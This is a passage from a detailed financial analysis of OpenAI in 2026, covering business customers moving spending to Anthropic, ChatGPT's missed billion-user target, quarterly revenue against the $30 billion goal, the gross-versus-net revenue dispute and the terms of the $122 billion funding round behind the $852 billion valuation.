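OpenAI loses business when a paying customer cancels or shifts spending to a rival. It fails to win new business when a new buyer chooses a rival from the start, or when an existing customer gives a rival new work. Either can cause a missed target, but losing business puts existing revenue at risk, while failing to win it means only that the company was too optimistic about growth. Distinguishing the two requires tracking the same customers' payments to both companies over time.

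In *Anthropic's breakout month*, published by Ramp, Kharazian used the company's records for January 2026 to test whether businesses were replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, adding Anthropic alongside it, or choosing Anthropic as their first AI supplier. Kharazian ruled out replacement because about 4% of business customers cancelled each month at both companies. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so most of them seemed to be adding a second supplier.

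The test can miss lost business, because a company can move nearly all its work to Claude and keep a small OpenAI account open. It would then count as a customer of both and would not affect churn, though OpenAI would have lost most of the company's spending. This matters most for developers who pay by use and have no subscription to cancel.

The share of companies on Ramp paying OpenAI then fell by 1.5 points in February, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI developer, according to its *How did Anthropic do it?*. Ordinary churn of 4% would have taken 1.4 points off OpenAI's 35.9% share if it had won no new customers that month. It surely won some, so cancellations probably rose a little. But OpenAI was doing badly with companies buying AI for the first time. Anthropic won about 70% of the contests between the two for these customers and, according to Axios, took more than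 73% of first-time buyers' spending.

Kharazian could not find a purely technical reason for this. Codex was cheaper than Claude Code and about as good, and Anthropic was still rationing Claude. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become fashionable, especially after a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense. The evidence was thin, mainly public endorsements from the singer Katy Perry and a US senator.

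Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) added that 52% of the companies paying either developer were paying both. Combined with the April figures, this is enough to estimate how many paid only one. Adding the two companies' shares counts everyone who pays both twice, so the sum is 1.52 times the share of companies that pay at least one:

(34.4% + 32.3%) ÷ 1.52 = 43.9%

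| Share of companies on Ramp paying | January 2026 | April 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Both OpenAI and Anthropic | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| Only OpenAI | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| Only Anthropic | 3.5% | 11.6% |
| At least one of them | 39.4% | 43.9% |

The share of companies paying only OpenAI fell by half in three months, mostly because companies added Anthropic. The share paying only Anthropic grew by 8.1 points, because the share paying at least one of the two developers rose by 4.5 points and the share paying OpenAI fell by 3.6 points. By this rough accounting, slightly more than half of the growth came from customers OpenAI never won and the rest from customers it lost. These are net figures, so companies that moved in opposite directions cancel out.

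The share of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI fell from 79% to about 66% over the same period. Kharazian had written in January that this overlap would shrink if companies were trying out Anthropic before settling on one supplier. Ramp's May newsletter also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, though they may not all have come from OpenAI.

Measured by revenue, customers OpenAI never won explain much more of its shortfall than customers it lost. Anthropic added roughly $20 billion of annualised revenue in the first quarter, almost as much as OpenAI's total. If most of that had come from OpenAI's existing sales, OpenAI's revenue would have collapsed, but it grew.

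There is much less evidence about consumers. Rolfes put ChatGPT's churn at 41% a year, without a clear source or a comparable figure for Gemini. At a constant rate, that is about 4.3% a month, close to what Ramp found for business customers of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Rolfes's figure is right, the defections that worried the Journal's sources were expensive but not unusual for an AI company.

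### The swings of autumn 2026

If business customers change supplier easily, their spending should follow the quality and price of each new model. OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September to good reviews and GPT-6.2 in mid-November to mixed reviews. The Journal used data from OpenRouter to show what customers did. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single account. The payments company Stripe owns it, and Menlo Ventures had invested in it.

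The data cover some 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, a Journal article from October. Most of the spending comes from young companies that build AI products, with some from older technology firms and large enterprises. OpenAI received about a quarter of these customers' spending on the two developers at the start of 2026 and about half in September. Freedom Bunker, describing the chart in the Journal's December article, put OpenAI's share at about 20% in January, nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6, and around 35% by early December.

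The move towards OpenAI began before GPT-6. In June OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of models designed to be cheap to run, and soon cut the price of one of them by 80%. David Hsu, chief executive of the software company Retool, told the Journal that Retool now mostly used OpenAI, mainly because of GPT-5.6, and was saving about 20%. Retool had also avoided Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days, which Retool's contracts did not allow. David Zhu of the sales software company Reevo moved work to OpenAI to save money and depend less on one supplier, and said the preference could change again.

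The move back probably began before GPT-6.2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and promoted its lower cost. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reported that in October it was the top model by spending on Vercel, another service that connects developers to many models. An earlier start would help explain why OpenAI's revenue was already flat in October. GPT-6.2 may have failed to reverse a decline that Anthropic had started. Google was competing for the same customers by then. Forlini reported that Google's Neon model, released in late November, was gaining share on OpenRouter.

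Other data show much smaller swings. On Vercel, Anthropic received at least 61% of all spending in every month from December 2025 to August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In August it had 64%, just before OpenRouter showed the two companies level. Ramp's customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for a few days in mid-September, and by the end of that week Anthropic was back in front. In October, spending on tokens grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). (Freedom Bunker estimated from Ramp's charts that spending on OpenAI's tokens had halved in the ten weeks after its September peak. That is hard to square with Ramp's own figure for October unless nearly all of the fall came in November.)

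OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily the average company switches, because its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy. Vercel estimated that a model loses half its use in about six weeks, but many customers who leave a model move to another from the same developer. When nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 cut back on it in August, more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

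Still, a few businesses that switch quickly can move the totals. Ramp found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. These are at most 700 companies, mostly venture-backed technology and finance firms. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes AI as a category with "low lock-in and minimal switching costs".

The share of businesses on Ramp paying OpenAI held up better over a full year than the spring figures suggested. It was 40.6% in October 2026, the same as a year earlier, while Anthropic's share rose from 16.6% to 44.8%, according to Freedom Bunker. These figures are not directly comparable with those for January and April. Ramp must have revised its older data, because its earlier posts put OpenAI below 37% in late 2025. The new figures again suggest that Anthropic grew mainly by winning business that OpenAI did not have.

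Spending figures from the autumn also weakened the assumption that total demand was holding up. Spending on tokens by Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July but grew by only 1.5% over August and September combined, and Anthropic's part of it fell by 13% in September. In October, spending on AI rose by 1.65% while the average price of a token fell by 21%, so customers were using more AI but hardly paying more for it. Some of the use had moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These accounted for 56% of the tokens on Vercel in August but only 14% of the spending. Competition from Google and Anthropic therefore explains OpenAI's misses in the spring better than it explains the flat revenue of October and November.

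### What a shift to rivals would mean for suppliers

If customers were only switching suppliers, the world would still need about as many chips and data centres, but different companies would profit from them. Oracle and CoreWeave would suffer most and Nvidia relatively little, while Microsoft and Amazon, which supply both OpenAI and Anthropic, would recover from Anthropic some of what they lost on OpenAI. Investors had begun to price in such a shift before April, by which time shares linked to OpenAI were lagging far behind those linked to Google's parent company.

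Customers' move to Google and Anthropic would also change which chips are used. Google runs Gemini mostly on processors it designs with Broadcom, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. When a ChatGPT user moves to Gemini, Nvidia can lose a little business and Broadcom can gain some, even though Broadcom is also an OpenAI partner.

A supplier that loses OpenAI's business may be able to rent the same building to a competitor. SpaceX similarly rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own Grok models. Oracle would have found this easier in the spring, when Anthropic was desperate for capacity, than in December, when spending on AI was barely growing.

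Easy switching is also a risk for Anthropic's suppliers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from customers who pay for what they use. These customers can spend less without cancelling a contract, but most of Anthropic's computing contracts, like OpenAI's, run for years.

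## How far OpenAI fell short, and how its figures moved afterwards

The Journal's April article gave a figure for only one of the targets OpenAI missed, which was one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. OpenAI gave investors fuller figures during the rest of 2026, and most of those figures leaked. They make it possible to estimate how far OpenAI fell short on users and to check whether the early revenue misses put the year's total at risk.

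### How many users short, and how many months late

| Date | Weekly active users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| End of 2025 | About 860 million (estimated), against a target of 1 billion |
| February 2026 | 900 million to 920 million |
| First quarter of 2026, average | 905 million |
| Late July 2026 | Close to 1 billion |
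| Third quarter of 2026 | About 1.18 billion (calculated) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives most of the user counts up to February 2026, but none is for the end of December 2025, the deadline for reaching one billion. Assuming steady growth between the early October and late February counts, ChatGPT had about 860 million users at the deadline, roughly 140 million, or 14%, short of the target. The Information reported that ChatGPT was still just short of one billion in late July, about seven months after the deadline.

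The target was ambitious but not far above ChatGPT's existing growth trend. From February to early October 2025, ChatGPT gained a little over 50 million weekly users a month. At that pace, it would have ended the year with about 950 million, about 50 million short of the target. Instead, its monthly gain fell to between 20 and 25 million. That slowdown, which Jin's sources described, accounts for the other 90 million or so of the 140 million shortfall.

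The number of users may even have fallen for a few weeks in the spring. Exame's *OpenAI fatura quase US$ 6 bilhões no 1º trimestre* (2026), citing The Information, gave about 920 million for February and an average of 905 million for the quarter, and took the lower average as a sign of weaker use at other times. The average is weak evidence by itself, because January's figure would be lower than February's if the number of users were growing. But OpenAI's count at the end of March was only a little over 900 million, which suggests a small decline after February.

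ChatGPT's paying subscribers rose from about 47 million at the end of 2025 to 55 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Exame. OpenAI was therefore gaining more subscribers than it was losing around the time the Journal published its article.

Two other counts of a billion users do not show that ChatGPT reached the target, which was for weekly users. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026. OpenAI's announcement of 31 July referred to "active users" of its models, which is not the same as weekly users of ChatGPT.

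User growth then seems to have picked up sharply. OpenAI told investors in November that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These figures imply 1.18 billion weekly users. Even if OpenAI had rounded 95 million up to 100 million, ChatGPT would have gained more than 100 million weekly users in about two months, as many as in the previous five months. Students returning in September probably account for some of the increase.

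### Revenue against the $30 billion target

OpenAI booked about $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and had told investors to expect $30 billion for the year. Revenue would have to grow by 19% each quarter to reach that total. Because revenue was rising every month, multiplying the first quarter by four greatly overstates how far behind OpenAI was. That calculation gives $22.8 billion, 24% below the $30 billion forecast.

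This is also why a company can miss its early monthly targets and still reach its yearly one. Monthly targets normally rise through the year, so the early months contribute least to the total. Suppose OpenAI had wanted $6.3 billion in the first quarter and fell 10% short. The missing $0.6 billion would be 2% of $30 billion, and OpenAI could make it up by earning 2.5% more than planned over the other three quarters.

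Missing a subscriber target early in the year reduces annual revenue more than missing it later, because a customer who fails to subscribe in January usually pays nothing in February or March either. A million missing subscribers at $20 a month would cost OpenAI $240 million over the year if they were missing from January onward, but only $20 million if they were missing just in December. The missed targets in early 2026 were therefore a reason for concern, though a strong summer could easily make up for them.

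OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion. Jin and Driebusch reported in the Journal in August, in *OpenAI’s second-quarter sales show tepid growth compared with Anthropic*, that the result disappointed some shareholders. The growth looked slow next to that of Anthropic, which had more than doubled its revenue to $11.6 billion in the same three months, but it was almost exactly what OpenAI needed to reach $30 billion.

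Revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the rise to new models, lower prices and agents that automate work for customers. Nobody outside OpenAI has a fourth-quarter figure yet, but annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, a pace that would bring in $12.5 billion a quarter.

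| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | A steady path to $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Fourth | $12.5 billion (estimated) | $9.5 billion |
| Year | $34.9 billion | $30.0 billion |

OpenAI was therefore heading for about $35 billion, some 16% above its target and 2.7 times the $13.07 billion that Quartz (2026) reported from its audited accounts for 2025. The estimate matches the company's December forecast of $35 billion. The fourth-quarter figure is an estimate, but OpenAI already had $22.4 billion after nine months, so it would miss its $30 billion target only if revenue fell by about a quarter from the third quarter to the fourth.

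OpenAI spent heavily to get this growth. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but most of that improvement only reversed the second quarter's increase from $1.22 in the first.

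### Gross and net revenue

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The actual figure was much lower. Documents OpenAI had given investors put annualised revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September, the Financial Times reported on 8 October. Two funds that hold semiconductor shares fell by 2% to 3% that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*.

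The usual explanation for the $20 billion gap between the two figures, which were nine days apart, is that the higher one was gross revenue and the lower one net. OpenAI had not lost those sales. Gross and net revenue differ when a customer buys an AI model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Gross revenue is everything the customer pays, with the cloud company's part recorded as an expense. Net revenue is only what the AI company receives.

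Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and deducts the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI would record only its own share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. The accounting method changes reported revenue but not the cash that either company keeps.

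In March, OpenAI counted as revenue only the 20% it received when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. But when OpenAI sells directly to a customer, it reports the full price, including the 20% it passes to Microsoft.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* notes that these methods inflate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The effect is too small to change which company is larger. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and these sales made up half its revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). If both proportions still held in 2026, removing the partners' share would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 8%:

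$17 billion × (1 − 0.50 × 0.16) = $15.6 billion

That is Anthropic's third quarter counted roughly as OpenAI counts, and it is still more than half as large again as OpenAI's $10 billion.

### How $50 billion became $70 billion

Sources disagree about who made the conversion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI itself had indicated to investors that the figure was approaching $70 billion, and that the discrepancy came mainly from an attempt to compare it directly with Anthropic. If that is right, OpenAI presented the more flattering of two measures while negotiating with investors for more money. The Financial Times' source said investors had "grossed up" OpenAI's figures, which would mean the investors misled themselves.

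CNBC had reported the higher figure as $68 billion. Its source later said this counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). For partners' cuts alone to add about $20 billion, partners would have to be selling OpenAI's products at a rate of $20 billion a year if OpenAI kept none of the price, or $25 billion if it kept 20%. That is a lot compared with OpenAI's own revenue of $50 billion, though not impossible.

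Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* describes the calculation differently. Investors first estimated OpenAI's annualised revenue in August at $40 billion. They then learned that revenue had grown by about 70%, and applied that growth to the August figure:

$40 billion × 1.7 = $68 billion

This gives exactly the number that CNBC reported, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI's revenue grew by 70% in a month. If it had, and annualised revenue had reached $50 billion in September, the August figure would have been about $29 billion. OpenAI would have earned about $2.5 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September. For the quarter to total $10 billion, it would need to have earned $3.4 billion in July, so revenue would have fallen by more than a quarter in August before rising by 70% in September.

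The figures fit much better if the 70% growth covered the whole third quarter. Annualised revenue would then have risen from about $29 billion at the end of June to $50 billion at the end of September. Steady growth between those points would give about $9.7 billion in revenue for the quarter, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* (2026) had put annualised revenue at roughly $30 billion in May, which also fits. Mills wrote that enterprise sales had more than doubled "since July", so at least one of the growth figures covered more than a month.

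On that path, OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of August would have been about $42 billion without adjusting for partners. Investors who took $40 billion for August and added 70% would have counted most of the summer's growth twice. This is an inference from the published figures, and it conflicts with the Financial Times' account, in which the $40 billion was already grossed up. Both mistakes could also have happened together. Either way, the quarterly revenue supports $50 billion as the right figure on OpenAI's usual basis, and Friar confirmed in a November interview that the company had ended the third quarter close to that level.

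### The stall in October and November

OpenAI told investors that it expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of 2026, mainly from business customers, according to onvista's *OpenAI peilt 2026 hochgerechnet 70 Milliarden Dollar Umsatz an* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report of 9 October. Reaching $70 billion would require 40% growth in three months, after about 70% growth in the previous three.

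Revenue then stopped growing. In early December the Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November at $50 billion, about where it had been two months earlier, and that this was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. NDTV Profit worked backwards from that percentage to a year-end target of around $62 billion. That is probably the wrong date for the target, since OpenAI had given investors a higher figure for the end of the year. If annualised revenue had grown steadily from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December, it would have stood at $62.6 billion at the end of November:

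$50 billion ÷ $62.6 billion = 80%

So the outlook in the Journal's report was probably the level OpenAI had expected to reach by then on its way to $70 billion. If so, none of the growth planned for October and November happened, which accounts for the entire 20% shortfall. OpenAI would have needed to grow by 40% in December alone to meet the year-end goal.

The evidence for this miss is stronger than for the misses reported in April. The Journal reported how large it was, and Friar had already confirmed the September figure that the Journal used as the baseline for the stall. In its reply to the Journal, included in the article carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI pointed to advertising and cybersecurity and did not dispute the numbers. But only one person gave the figure of nearly 20%.

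The measure is also less precise than it looks. According to the Journal, OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage. In March, The Decoder described a simpler method, which multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. If the usage part is based on a short period, one busy or quiet week could move the total by billions of dollars, but probably not by enough to hide two months of planned growth.

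The stall will make little difference to revenue in 2026. If OpenAI had grown steadily towards an annualised $70 billion, its fourth-quarter revenue would have been about $14.9 billion instead of $12.5 billion, and the year's total about 7% higher. The stall matters much more for 2027, because OpenAI will start the year from a lower level. OpenAI expected revenue of $105 billion that year, according to CNA. To reach that from an annualised $70 billion, it would have to grow by about 6.5% a month and end the year at around $150 billion annualised. From $50 billion, it would have to grow by almost 12% a month and end at around $190 billion.

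### Whether the missed targets were realistic

OpenAI's internal revenue targets for early 2026 remain secret, but its later figures give some idea of how demanding they were. The company started the year with annualised revenue of about $20 billion and had given investors a target of $30 billion for the year. To reach that through steady growth, it needed about $5.5 billion in the first quarter, or $5.7 billion if its starting pace was nearer $21 billion. It earned $5.7 billion, so it was on course for the investor target, as The Information also judged in May, but it reportedly missed its internal goal for the quarter.

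The internal goal was therefore almost certainly more demanding than the one for investors, unless OpenAI had planned for unusually fast growth in the first few months and slower growth later. Companies often give investors an easier target than they give their staff, because missing a target publicly does more damage than missing it privately. Two sets of targets would also explain Friar's claim in April that OpenAI was beating its plan, if she meant the $30 billion target.

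Beating the $30 billion target by 16% is weaker evidence of success than it sounds. OpenAI was raising money when it gave investors that target, so it had good reason to choose one it could reach. An outsider learns very little about a business just from knowing that it missed a hard target or beat an easy one.

The company's spending based on a target is more informative. If OpenAI had ordered computing power to match its internal goals, even a small miss would have left it with bills it had expected to pay with customers' money. The Journal's sources said Friar worried about this in the spring, but they did not say which forecast the contracts relied on. OpenAI's expected spending for 2026 also rose much faster than its expected revenue, so beating the revenue target did not reduce its cash burn.

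OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October and November, even though it had better models, lower prices and some 300 million more weekly users than in March. That is worse news than anything in the April article, and outsiders can judge it without knowing any target. In the spring OpenAI was still growing by 18% a quarter, which disappointed people who had hoped for more.

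## What the $122 billion funding round and the $852 billion valuation depended on

OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion in cash and expected to burn $45 billion that year, so it needed investors' money even though its revenue was growing. It closed a funding round on 31 March, four weeks before the Journal's article. Headlines described the round as $122 billion raised, but OpenAI (2026) called it "committed capital", and less than a third of it seems to have arrived by the time the round closed.

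### How the round added up to $852 billion

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion on 27 February, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon was to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. They valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, which investors call the pre-money valuation. Over the next month other investors promised another $12 billion. They included Microsoft, a long list of investment funds, and individuals who put in more than $3 billion through their banks. Adding all the new money gives the post-money valuation:

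$730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

The new investors were therefore buying about 14% of the company, and Amazon nearly 6%.

This arithmetic counts all of Amazon's investment as cash, although Amazon had attached conditions to $35 billion of it. Without that money, the same share price would have given a valuation of $817 billion, only 4% lower. The conditions mattered much more for OpenAI's ability to pay its bills than for its valuation.

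| Investor | Promised | When the money was due |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion by 31 March, $35 billion on conditions |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Probably in instalments |
| Others | $12 billion | Probably by the close on 31 March |

OpenAI's cash balance gives an estimate of how much investors paid at once. It rose from about $40 billion to $73 billion in the first quarter, while the company burned $3.7 billion:

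$73 billion − $40 billion + $3.7 billion = $36.7 billion

If OpenAI had no other large source of cash, investors had paid in about $37 billion, or 30% of the round. OpenAI had not drawn on its credit line of about $4.7 billion. Amazon's first payment and the $12 billion from the smaller investors would account for $27 billion of the $37 billion. The remaining $10 billion would match a first instalment from either SoftBank or Nvidia.

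Nvidia's accounts also suggest that it paid OpenAI in instalments. In the six months to 26 July, it added a net $31.0 billion to its holdings in all private companies, with $17.9 billion of that in the quarter that included March and $13.1 billion in the next (Nvidia, 2026). A German investor site reported that Nvidia put its whole $30 billion into OpenAI in March, but this would be possible only if Nvidia had also sold about $12 billion of other private holdings that quarter or recorded part of the investment elsewhere.

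SoftBank's payments had fixed dates and only the usual closing conditions, though the last two could have come due earlier if OpenAI had listed its shares. SoftBank borrowed to make the payments and paid the final $10 billion on 1 October, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*.

### Amazon's conditions

Amazon described its terms in its 30 April quarterly report, which Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes. It had bought $15 billion of OpenAI preferred shares in the first quarter. It could buy the other $35 billion at any time, and had to do so if OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States.

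Amazon published the contract with the milestone blacked out. According to the technology news site GeekWire, if the milestone were reached, Amazon would have five business days to buy all the remaining shares. For an IPO, it would have until four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a confidential filing or five business days after the filing became public, whichever came later. The commitment was to expire at the end of 2028.

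Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) called the milestone technological. Calcbench, citing the Financial Times, identified it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Altman seemed to deny this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But he was describing deals that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, and Amazon's contract might instead have required a payment at that point.

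When the Journal's article appeared, $35 billion of the round, or 29% of the headline sum, depended on a secret milestone, an IPO or Amazon's goodwill. Friar had doubts about an IPO in 2026, but waiting until the company's accounts were ready could also have meant waiting for that money. Weak revenue could have delayed the IPO too, and with it the $35 billion, just as OpenAI needed it more. The risk was not immediate, because OpenAI had $73 billion in cash and at that time planned to burn only $25 billion in 2026.

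The risk soon went away because Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites a filing of 31 July. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. If OpenAI had met the milestone in the last days of June, the five-day deadline could have fallen in July and split the payment between two quarters. More likely, Amazon chose to invest without being obliged to, since it was free to buy in parts and neither company announced that OpenAI had met the milestone.

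A voluntary purchase would not have required much confidence in OpenAI. The contract fixed the share price, which did not divide evenly into $35 billion, so the commitment came to $34,999,999,447.98. By July, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI was planning to list at close to $1 trillion, so the February price probably looked cheap.

### When suppliers are also investors

Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the $122 billion, or about two-thirds, and both sell computing power to OpenAI. Critics call such deals circular, because OpenAI can spend the money on the investors' own products. The investors then report the spending as sales, and their shareholders may mistake it for independent demand.

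The Amazon deal fits this description well. OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, and promised to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips. The extra spending averages $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's $50 billion investment would cover the first four years. If the two companies ended their collaboration agreement, Amazon would no longer have to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares, according to GeekWire.

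OpenAI committed to use five gigawatts of Nvidia systems, three for answering users and two for training. At the price per gigawatt that Tunguz used for Broadcom's chips, these systems would cost around $175 billion, nearly six times Nvidia's investment. OpenAI would rent much of this capacity from cloud companies, so the money would reach Nvidia indirectly.

Financing a customer can cost Nvidia much less than it invests, because its chips are so profitable. In the quarter to July, its AI chip division kept 71 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. At that margin, if Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI and all of it comes back as chip orders, filling those orders costs about $2.9 billion. Nvidia then gets $10 billion of OpenAI shares for $2.9 billion, provided OpenAI would not otherwise have bought the chips. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold them to someone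 else for cash, so the shares cost it the full $10 billion.

The amounts are also small next to Nvidia's other business. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in that quarter, so even if the whole $30 billion returned as orders, it would equal less than a third of the quarter's sales. Circular financing could explain part of OpenAI's spending, but not most of the demand for Nvidia's chips.

Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers have helped airlines pay for new planes. The supplier knows what its product is worth, and can often take it back and resell it if the customer fails. Selling shares is also safer than borrowing for a young company like OpenAI, which does not have to repay Amazon or Nvidia if its growth slows.

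Financing a customer becomes dangerous when the customer could not pay without it and the supplier depends on such customers for its sales. In the late 1990s Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker, lent heavily to new telephone companies so that they could buy from it. When many of those companies failed, Lucent lost both the money it had lent them and their business. Amazon and Nvidia are in a stronger position because they have large profits and many customers that pay from their own earnings.

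In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's obligations at OpenAI's Ohio site, which is a riskier kind of exposure. SB Energy, a company backed by SoftBank, is developing the site, which will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively in return for the guarantee. Nvidia has to pay if the affiliate defaults in certain ways. As with Lucent's loans, the losses would most likely come when demand was weak, in this case for AI, and Nvidia's other sales were falling too.

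The $105 billion is a maximum, however. The guarantees cover parts of the rent and power payments for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. They take effect in nine phases as the buildings are finished, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Each guarantee then shrinks over a 20-year lease, and all of them end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia earned $63.7 billion in operating profit in one quarter and could absorb a large loss. Still, its guarantees for all other data-centre tenants came to only $3.5 billion, so OpenAI accounted for 97% of the total.

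### What OpenAI would have to earn to be worth $852 billion

At the time of the round OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $24 billion:

$852 billion ÷ $24 billion = 35.5

Investors valued OpenAI at 35.5 times its annualised revenue, or about 30 times using the pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash. If OpenAI had kept 20% of its revenue as profit, it would have needed 178 years at its March rate of sales to earn $852 billion. The multiple mainly reflects how much investors expected sales to grow.

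To find how much growth the $852 billion valuation required, Rolfes calculated in the June note for PitchBook how much free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, OpenAI would need in 2030 for that to be a fair price. Rolfes assumed that shareholders require a return of 10% a year, that there are five years of fast change, and that free cash flow then grows by 3% a year forever. The answer was $95 billion to $105 billion.

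A simplified version gives nearly the same result. Investors who want 10% a year need their $852 billion to become $1,372 billion after five years. At that point, a business whose cash flow grows by 3% forever is worth roughly its yearly cash flow divided by the difference between 10% and 3%. So the cash flow has to be:

$852 billion × 1.10⁵ × (0.10 − 0.03) = $96 billion

This version leaves out both the cash OpenAI will burn before 2030 and the cash it already had. The $218 billion of burn that OpenAI forecast in February for 2026 to 2029 has a present value of about $169 billion at a 10% discount rate. The new investment and the $40 billion already in the bank came to $162 billion. The two omissions almost cancel out, but not under OpenAI's later, larger burn forecasts.

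The answer depends heavily on the return that investors require, also called the discount rate. Rolfes used only one, but the same formula gives the others:

| Required return | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed if 25% of it becomes free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $63 billion | $250 billion |
| 10% | $96 billion | $384 billion |
| 12% | $135 billion | $541 billion |
| 15% | $206 billion | $823 billion |

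A higher required rate of return raises the revenue OpenAI would need in 2030, because the investment has to grow more by then and each dollar of later cash flow is worth less. Ten per cent is lenient for OpenAI, since it is about what the American stock market as a whole has returned over the long run, and buyers of a private company with heavy losses normally want more. At 15%, OpenAI would need more than twice the $350 billion in 2030 revenue that it forecast in July.

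The growth assumption, on the other hand, is pessimistic. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow by almost 50% a year between 2027 and 2030, and a business growing that fast would not suddenly slow to 3%. If its free cash flow instead grew by 20% a year until 2035 and by 3% after that, OpenAI would need only about $48 billion of free cash flow in 2030 at a 10% discount rate. That is half of Rolfes's figure, and the only change is to an assumption that nobody can check today.

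Rolfes concluded that OpenAI fell short of the free cash flow it needed by a factor of three to seven. That ratio cannot come from the note's free cash flow figures, because the current figure is negative. It seems to come from the note's revenue figures, which compare the $380 billion to $700 billion needed in 2030 with $90 billion to $120 billion. The note labels the second range as actual figures for the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion annualized.

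OpenAI's July forecast of $350 billion in revenue is a more useful comparison. The company would have to turn 27% of that into free cash flow to reach $96 billion. Even if OpenAI met the forecast, its revenue would be 8% below the bottom of the range in Rolfes's note. OpenAI is much further from that cash flow, since it planned to burn $278 billion over the five years to 2030. The March valuation therefore makes sense mainly as a bet on what happens after 2030.

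### What investors did after the Journal's article

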